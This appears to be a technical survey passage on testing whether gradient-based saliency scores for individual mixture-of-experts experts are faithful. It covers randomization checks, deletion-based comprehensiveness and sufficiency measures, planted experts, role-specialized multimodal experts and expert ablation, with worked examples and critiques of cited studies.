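Grouping tokens by their features is safer than grouping them by their sensitivity profiles, because clustering noisy profiles always produces groups that look different. Grouping by active neurons is another option, and it is closer to the source of the differences between Jacobians. Either way, each group's average should be reported with the group's total routing weight.

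The best number of groups is unclear. The 11 groups of meaning among 20 features suggest that two or three won't be enough for many experts, but unrelated topics may need the same computation. For example, an expert might close brackets the same way in Java and LaTeX. The groups' profiles would then be similar along the relevant directions, and one could merge them.

Lasy and colleagues provide some indirect support for grouping. Their explanations of routing in gpt-oss-20b scored 0.417 when the explaining model was given whole passages in which an expert was active, and 0.495 when it was given passages grouped by autoencoder feature. These scores are for written explanations of expert selection, so they don't show that clustering improves output sensitivities.

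One can also choose a direction for the output. If w is the encoder row of an output feature from Zhuo and colleagues' autoencoder and v is an input direction, the single number

g_e · wᵀ J_e v

measures how strongly v moves that output feature through expert e under fixed routing. In the example above, this could show whether a loop condition makes the expert write something about algorithms or merely changes the length of its output. Nobody seems to have published such input-output scores for routed experts yet.

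### Scoring whole experts

Most gradient-based work on real mixture-of-experts language models scores whole experts instead of their input features. These scores depend heavily on the quantity chosen.

*Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (Siddiky, 2026) compares two scores for Mixtral's 256 experts (eight in each of 32 layers). The usage score is the share of a layer's selections that go to an expert. The gradient score is the average size of the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to the expert's row of router weights. On ten harmless prompts, it took 151 experts on average to account for 80% of total usage, but only 52 to account for 80% of the total gradient. Usage was most selective in layers 8 to 15, while the gradients were concentrated in the last layers.

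Part of the difference in concentration comes from how usage is defined. Usage adds up to one in each layer, and with two experts per token, no expert can have more than half of a layer's usage. Covering 80% of the total would therefore take at least 52 experts, even if each layer sent every token to the same two. The gradient score has no such limit. It's also a derivative with respect to router weights, so it can't show which input features an expert responds to. With so few prompts, it is safe to conclude only that frequent use and a large gradient are different properties.

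*Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* combines attribution with blocking experts. Blocking the ten top-ranked experts for geographical questions lowered the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the correct answer's rank) by 43% in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 76% in OLMoE. The paper attributes the smaller drop in Qwen to its shared experts, which always run and can compensate for the blocked ones. That is plausible, but the two models also differ in depth and training. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.68 between attention heads and experts and interprets it as routing driven by meaning, but the correlation would also arise if both responded to the same words. The paper limits its claims to models of around 7 billion parameters with a fixed number of active experts.

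Xu and colleagues tested how well gradient scores identify influential experts. For each of 24 questions, they measured the effects of 32 combinations of two or three expert replacements. First-order gradient scores identified 54% of the five most influential combinations in Qwen3.6 and 63% in Gemma4. Adding second derivatives at five points along the path raised this to 63% and 78%, and adding an estimate of later expert switches raised it to 79% and 83%. The last gain is clear for Qwen but within the margin of error for Gemma. Even measuring each replacement separately and adding up the effects identified only 69% and 77%, so scores for single experts can miss the most influential combinations.

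## Testing whether an expert's scores are faithful

An expert's saliency scores can look sensible even if they mostly reflect the scale of the inputs, a programming error or a different expert. The following tests look for such failures:

1. Replace the expert's weights with random numbers and check that the scores change.
2. Delete the highest-scoring features under fixed routing and measure how much the expert's output changes.
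3. Repeat the deletion under free routing.
4. Compare both results with deleting the same number of randomly chosen features.
5. Repeat the tests with other random seeds and replacement values.
6. Apply the method to planted experts, which one builds to use particular features.
7. Delete the features that another expert ranks highest.

The last step is a proposal, while the others adapt tests that researchers already use on whole models. Under the reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), researchers should report at least one randomization check, one measure of faithfulness and one measure of stability.

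### Randomizing the expert's weights

If the scores stay the same after random numbers replace the expert's weights, they can't describe anything the expert learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this test for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared the new saliency maps with the originals. The plain gradient maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, gave practically the same maps even when all the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a model.

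For integrated gradients, the result depended on how the maps were compared. The rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately, but the correlation between their absolute values stayed high, partly because a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero whatever the weights are. Scores for experts usually discard the sign, so both correlations are worth computing.

The test for one expert randomizes only that expert's weights, as for the untrained experts in the earlier comparisons, and checks whether its scores change. Correct derivatives can fail this test if they are multiplied by each feature's standard deviation. For example, if x1 has a standard deviation of 10 and the other features have a standard deviation of 1, the earlier expert A, 3x1 + x2, gets the scaled scores (30, 1, 0). Most random linear experts would also rank x1 first. Testing the unscaled derivatives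 as well shows whether the similarity comes from the data or from the method.

A second check is to randomize the weights of another expert, B, in the same layer. With routing fixed, A's output doesn't depend on B's weights, so A's scores should stay exactly the same. If they change, the code has mixed up the experts.

Passing the randomization test is weak evidence of faithfulness. The gradient of a linear function is its weights, so it has to change when they do. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights also make a network less smooth and its gradients noisier, which alone could make two maps differ. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a later variant of the test that averages the results over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable.

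Whether a method passes also depends on the test data. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested them on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made two existing methods pass by comparing the gradients of all the labels and setting some scores to zero. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a failure is enough to reject the scores as a description of what the expert learned.

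### Deleting the highest-ranked features

If a ranking is faithful, deleting its top features should change the output more than deleting other features. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, is the usual reference for two measures of this:

Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top K% of features)

Sufficiency = f(x) − f(x with only the top K% of features)

High comprehensiveness means the output depended on the top features. Low sufficiency is better, because it means the top features alone nearly reproduce the output. When an expert returns a vector, both measures use the length of the change in that vector instead of a scalar difference. Averaging either measure over several values of K gives its AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), which depends less on any one K.

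Expert A outputs 4 at (1, 1, 0). With zero as the replacement value, its own ranking and the average random ranking give these results:

| Features in the top group | Comprehensiveness, A's ranking | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, A's ranking | Sufficiency, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.67 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |

A's ranking beats random deletion by 1.5 on both measures, and the gaps are equal because A adds up its features. For the capped expert min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 1), the output stays at 1 whether we delete either feature or keep only that feature, so both measures are 0 for a single feature. Low comprehensiveness can therefore come from redundancy in the expert rather than bad scores.

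Deleting x3 has no effect here because x3 is already zero. At (1, 1, 1), the router gives A a weight of 0.88, and A's contribution is 3.52. Deleting x3 still changes nothing under fixed routing, but it lowers the contribution to 2 under free routing. The test with free routing therefore suits scores that explain A's contribution. A ranking of inputs by how sensitive A's output is to them can be correct and still do badly on this test.

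Free routing also lets the model react to the deletion itself. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gave several language classifiers a component that detects masked inputs. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of a random ranking from 0.05 to 0.65, while the F1 score stayed at 58.2. A router that sends masked inputs to different experts could inflate the results in a similar way by accident.

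The comparison with random deletion needs many random draws and a statistical test across inputs. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) is a good example. For each of 30 sales series, it measured the gap between the results of deleting time steps in order of importance and in random order. The average gap differed from zero, with p < 0.001 for every random seed. RPATH tested routing in a similar way by comparing salient and non-salient regions.

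Some rankings do worse than random. *ICE* (2026) found this for 18 of 56 combinations it tested by deleting words from English texts.

Derivatives describe only small steps, so infidelity is a fairer test of them than deletion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) explains that infidelity uses the signed scores to predict the change in output between two inputs. For expert A, lowering x1 by 0.1 gives a predicted drop of 0.3, which matches the true drop. Testing small and large steps separately shows at which step sizes the prediction holds.

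### Changing the replacement value and the seed

The test shouldn't use the same perturbation as the scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method that scores features by zeroing them should in theory score at least as high as any other method in a deletion test that measures changes in probability. Such a test partly repeats the calculation that produced the scores. If the scores came from zeroing features, it's better for the test to replace features with values from other inputs.

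The choice of replacement can also change the conclusion. In *ICE*, results differed by up to 44 percentage points depending on how words were replaced. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites a study in which the order of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value. If a ranking beats random deletion only when inputs are replaced with zeros, the test may be measuring how the expert responds to unfamiliar inputs.

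Changing the seed can mean drawing new test inputs and random deletions, which shows how precise the result is for one trained model, or retraining the model, which shows whether the result is typical. Expert 3 in one model has no particular connection to expert 3 in another, so after retraining it makes more sense to compare the distribution of gaps over all experts. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compares explanations across equally accurate models and finds problems that no single model would reveal, though it cautions that this tests consistency, not correctness.

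### Planted experts

A planted expert provides a known answer to check the scores against. The simplest kind replaces a trained expert with a formula, such as 3x1 + x2, the capped sum or the product x1·x2. Testing on a formula catches programming errors and shows how the scores behave when features saturate or interact, but a formula is much simpler than most trained experts.

One can also train an expert on data whose labels depend only on chosen features. But the expert may learn to use a correlated feature instead, and scores that correctly reflect this would seem wrong.

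For language models, a compromise is to insert an expert that reads one chosen direction v of the hidden state and writes a fixed vector. The score of any unit direction u should then be proportional to |u · v|. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained small language models in which every expert has this structure, so these models would make a good test bed with trained weights.

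### Borrowing another expert's ranking

A ranking can beat random deletion just by listing features that matter to every expert. To find out whether it says anything about one expert in particular, one can delete the features that another expert ranks highest. In the earlier example, expert B computes −x1 + 2x2, so its top feature is x2. At (1, 1, 0), replacing one feature with zero has these effects:

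| Deleted feature | Change in A's output | Change in B's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x1, A's top feature | 3 | 1 |
| x2, B's top feature | 1 | 2 |

Each expert's output changes most when its own top feature is deleted. The changes can only be compared within a column, because one expert's output may vary on a much larger scale than the other's. In a layer with many experts, the test would use the average over all the borrowed rankings instead of a single one, with routing fixed and inputs identical.

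If a ranking borrowed from another expert works as well as the expert's own, both may still be faithful, because two experts can rely on the same features. The rankings might also agree because of how the data is scaled or, for scores taken at the model's input, because the experts share earlier layers. Borrowing a ranking from an untrained expert can help distinguish these explanations. If the untrained expert's ranking works just as well, the expert's own ranking reflects little that the expert learned.

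### Experts trained with perturbations

Some models use perturbations during training to give each expert a role. *I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) combines several modalities (types of input), such as a film's poster and its plot summary. It has a uniqueness expert for each modality, a synergy expert for information that arises only from combining them, and a redundancy expert for information they share. A soft router averages the experts' predictions.

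During training, each expert makes one prediction from the complete input and one for each modality, with a random vector in place of that modality. The role losses for classification compare these predictions:

- For the poster's uniqueness expert, a triplet loss pulls the complete prediction towards the one with a random plot and pushes it away from the one with a random poster.
- For the synergy expert, the loss reduces the cosine similarity between the complete prediction and each altered one.
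- For the redundancy expert, the loss increases those similarities.

*ConceptM³oE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for pathology, but adds Gaussian noise to a modality. It measures the change in an expert's prediction by the KL divergence, which is larger the more two probability distributions differ. The loss adds this divergence if the expert should ignore the modality and subtracts it if the expert should respond to it.

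Replacing a modality with noise is a weak test of the finished model, because training rewarded the experts for passing it. An expert can pass by detecting noise. Suppose the poster expert predicts "drama" for every real poster and "comedy" for every random vector. Its prediction changes when noise replaces the poster, but it ignores all the differences between real posters. Swapping in another film's poster would expose this, because the prediction wouldn't change. Tests on individual words or image patches are also more informative, since the role losses only replace whole modalities.

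Xin and colleagues also compared random vectors with zeros and averages as replacements during training. On an Alzheimer's dataset, accuracy was 65.1% with random vectors, 59.5% with zeros and 59.9% with averages. On ENRICO, a dataset of app screens, random vectors did slightly worse than both alternatives. Xin and colleagues interpret the results as support for using random vectors to isolate each kind of information, but accuracy doesn't measure how well the vectors do that.

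### Deletion tests on role-based experts

Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) extended this design in *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* by giving the experts a separate vector for every word or image patch. They tested whether the resulting model, FL-I²MoE, relied on particular pairs of words and patches. On a film dataset, deleting the pairs that ranked highest for the synergy expert lowered the F1 score from 0.679 to 0.560. Deleting random pairs from the same pool of important features lowered it to 0.570, so the ranking of pairs added little. On hate speech, the two kinds of deletion had practically the same effect (0.6798 and 0.6796).

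The group's next study, Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, asks whether explanations become more faithful when the experts' internal representations overlap less. It uses three datasets:

- ENRICO, where the model identifies the type of app screen from a screenshot and a wireframe.
- MIMIC-IV, where it predicts mortality from laboratory values, clinical notes and diagnostic codes.
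- MMIMDb, where it predicts film genres from posters and plots.

The researchers kept the role losses and added one of three penalties. The cosine penalty reduces the squared cosine between two experts' vectors for the same input. The CKA penalty reduces the similarity of their representations over a whole batch. The Barlow penalty reduces correlations between different dimensions of the two representations. It doesn't penalize correlations between matching dimensions, so two identical experts can have a Barlow penalty of zero if each expert's dimensions are uncorrelated with one another.

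The researchers tried 18 strengths for each penalty and dataset, with three random seeds. They kept the settings whose validation performance was within two percentage points of the unpenalized model's, and chose the one with the largest comprehensiveness gap between ranked and random deletion. The feature scores combined gradients with attention weights. They deleted 5% to 25% of the features by replacing them with the feature mean. The table shows the average gaps on test data, with standard deviations over the three seeds.

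| Dataset and measure | No penalty | Cosine | CKA | Barlow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENRICO, comprehensiveness | 13.2 ± 2.9 | 22.4 ± 4.6 | 29.1 ± 11.4 | 22.7 ± 8.8 |
| ENRICO, sufficiency | 8.8 ± 2.5 | 23.0 ± 5.7 | 16.2 ± 10.4 | 19.8 ± 7.5 |
| MIMIC-IV, comprehensiveness | 3.3 ± 1.4 | 5.6 ± 4.0 | 8.8 ± 3.0 | 5.3 ± 1.3 |
| MIMIC-IV, sufficiency | 3.8 ± 2.2 | 5.5 ± 3.3 | 8.4 ± 3.3 | 4.7 ± 2.1 |
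| MMIMDb, comprehensiveness | 20.4 ± 2.6 | 27.1 ± 4.9 | 24.7 ± 1.2 | 24.8 ± 2.8 |
| MMIMDb, sufficiency | 23.9 ± 2.7 | 26.2 ± 2.2 | 26.5 ± 0.8 | 26.1 ± 1.3 |

Higher is better for both gaps, since the sufficiency gap is the random result minus the ranked one. Every penalty increased every gap, but the selection favoured the penalized models, because each penalty had 18 chances to produce a large gap and the unpenalized model had one. If the averages over three seeds varied by chance as much as the ENRICO results with the CKA penalty suggest, the best of 18 independent settings would be about 12 points too high, compared with an observed gain of 16 points. Using separate test data doesn't fully remove this advantage, because the same trained models went through both evaluations. A fairer comparison would train 18 sets of unpenalized models and choose the best in the same way.

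The link between overlap and faithfulness is also weak. On MIMIC-IV, the Barlow penalty reduced the average CKA between experts from 0.43 to 0.13. The CKA penalty reduced it only to 0.30 but produced larger gaps. On MMIMDb, the selected strength of the CKA penalty was 0.0001. CKA can't exceed 1, so this penalty added at most 0.0001 to the training loss, yet the comprehensiveness gap rose by more than four points. Some of that gain may be variation between training runs.

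When comparing different models, a larger drop in output doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. Suppose one model adds up ten features and another multiplies a single feature by 10. If every input is 1, deleting the top feature lowers the output by 1 in the first model and by 10 in the second, even if both rankings are perfect. A penalty that makes a model rely on fewer features could therefore raise comprehensiveness without improving the scores. Dividing each drop by the largest drop possible from deleting the same number of features would correct for this, but finding that largest drop usually takes a lot of computation.

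An ablation on ENRICO separated the effects of the role losses and the CKA penalty:

| Role losses | CKA penalty | Comprehensiveness gap | Sufficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 16.5 | 13.5 |
| Yes | No | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| No | Yes | 17.5 | 10.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 29.1 | 16.2 |

The role losses alone lowered both gaps. Kim and colleagues conclude that experts need separate representations as well as assigned roles. With three seeds, the smaller differences in this table could be noise.

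They also tested the CKA penalty on synthetic data in which the correct role was known. With the penalty, the average routing weight of the correct expert rose from 31% to 42% and from 22% to 33% for the two uniqueness experts, from 16% to 27% for synergy, and from 26% to 40% for redundancy. Equal routing would give each of the four experts 25%, so the model without the penalty was close to chance overall. Even with the penalty, the synergy expert was barely above chance. This test measured the router's choices, so it doesn't show whether the feature scores are faithful.

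In a standard sparse model without roles, the CKA penalty raised the comprehensiveness gap on ENRICO from 20.2 to 29.0 and the sufficiency gap from 19.7 to 27.0, with almost no change in F1. The effect may therefore not depend on roles.

The main limitation for explaining individual experts is that Kim and colleagues summed the experts' maps before deleting features, and measured the output of the whole model. Suppose expert A relies on feature x1 and expert B on x2, but the method swaps their maps. The sum is the same, so the combined map passes the test although both experts' explanations are wrong. An evaluation would detect the swap if it deleted features by each expert's own ranking, measured that expert's output, and added the borrowed-ranking test.

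### Removing an expert

Removing an expert shows how much the model depends on it, but not which features the expert responds to. For example, an expert that returns the same large vector for every input has a Jacobian of zero, but removing it could ruin the model's predictions.

Ternovtsii and Bilak blocked single experts in language models with about 80 million parameters. Blocking an expert associated with time words lowered the probability of those words by 33.7%, and blocking a geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23.2%. Blocking an expert for numbers had no effect, because the router rarely chose it for the test prompts. The results support the labels as descriptions of what the first two experts add to the output, but they don't identify the input features that drive those experts.

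Blocking a random expert had no effect either, but this is a weak control. Each layer runs only about a dozen of its 1,024 experts per token, so a random expert usually wouldn't have been running anyway. Blocking another expert that did run would be a better comparison.

Removing an expert can also show whether its scores are worth reading. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing one expert from Mixtral's first layer lowered average accuracy on arithmetic, language and factual questions by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. Saliency scores for those seven could pass every deletion test and still explain very little about the model's answers to these questions.
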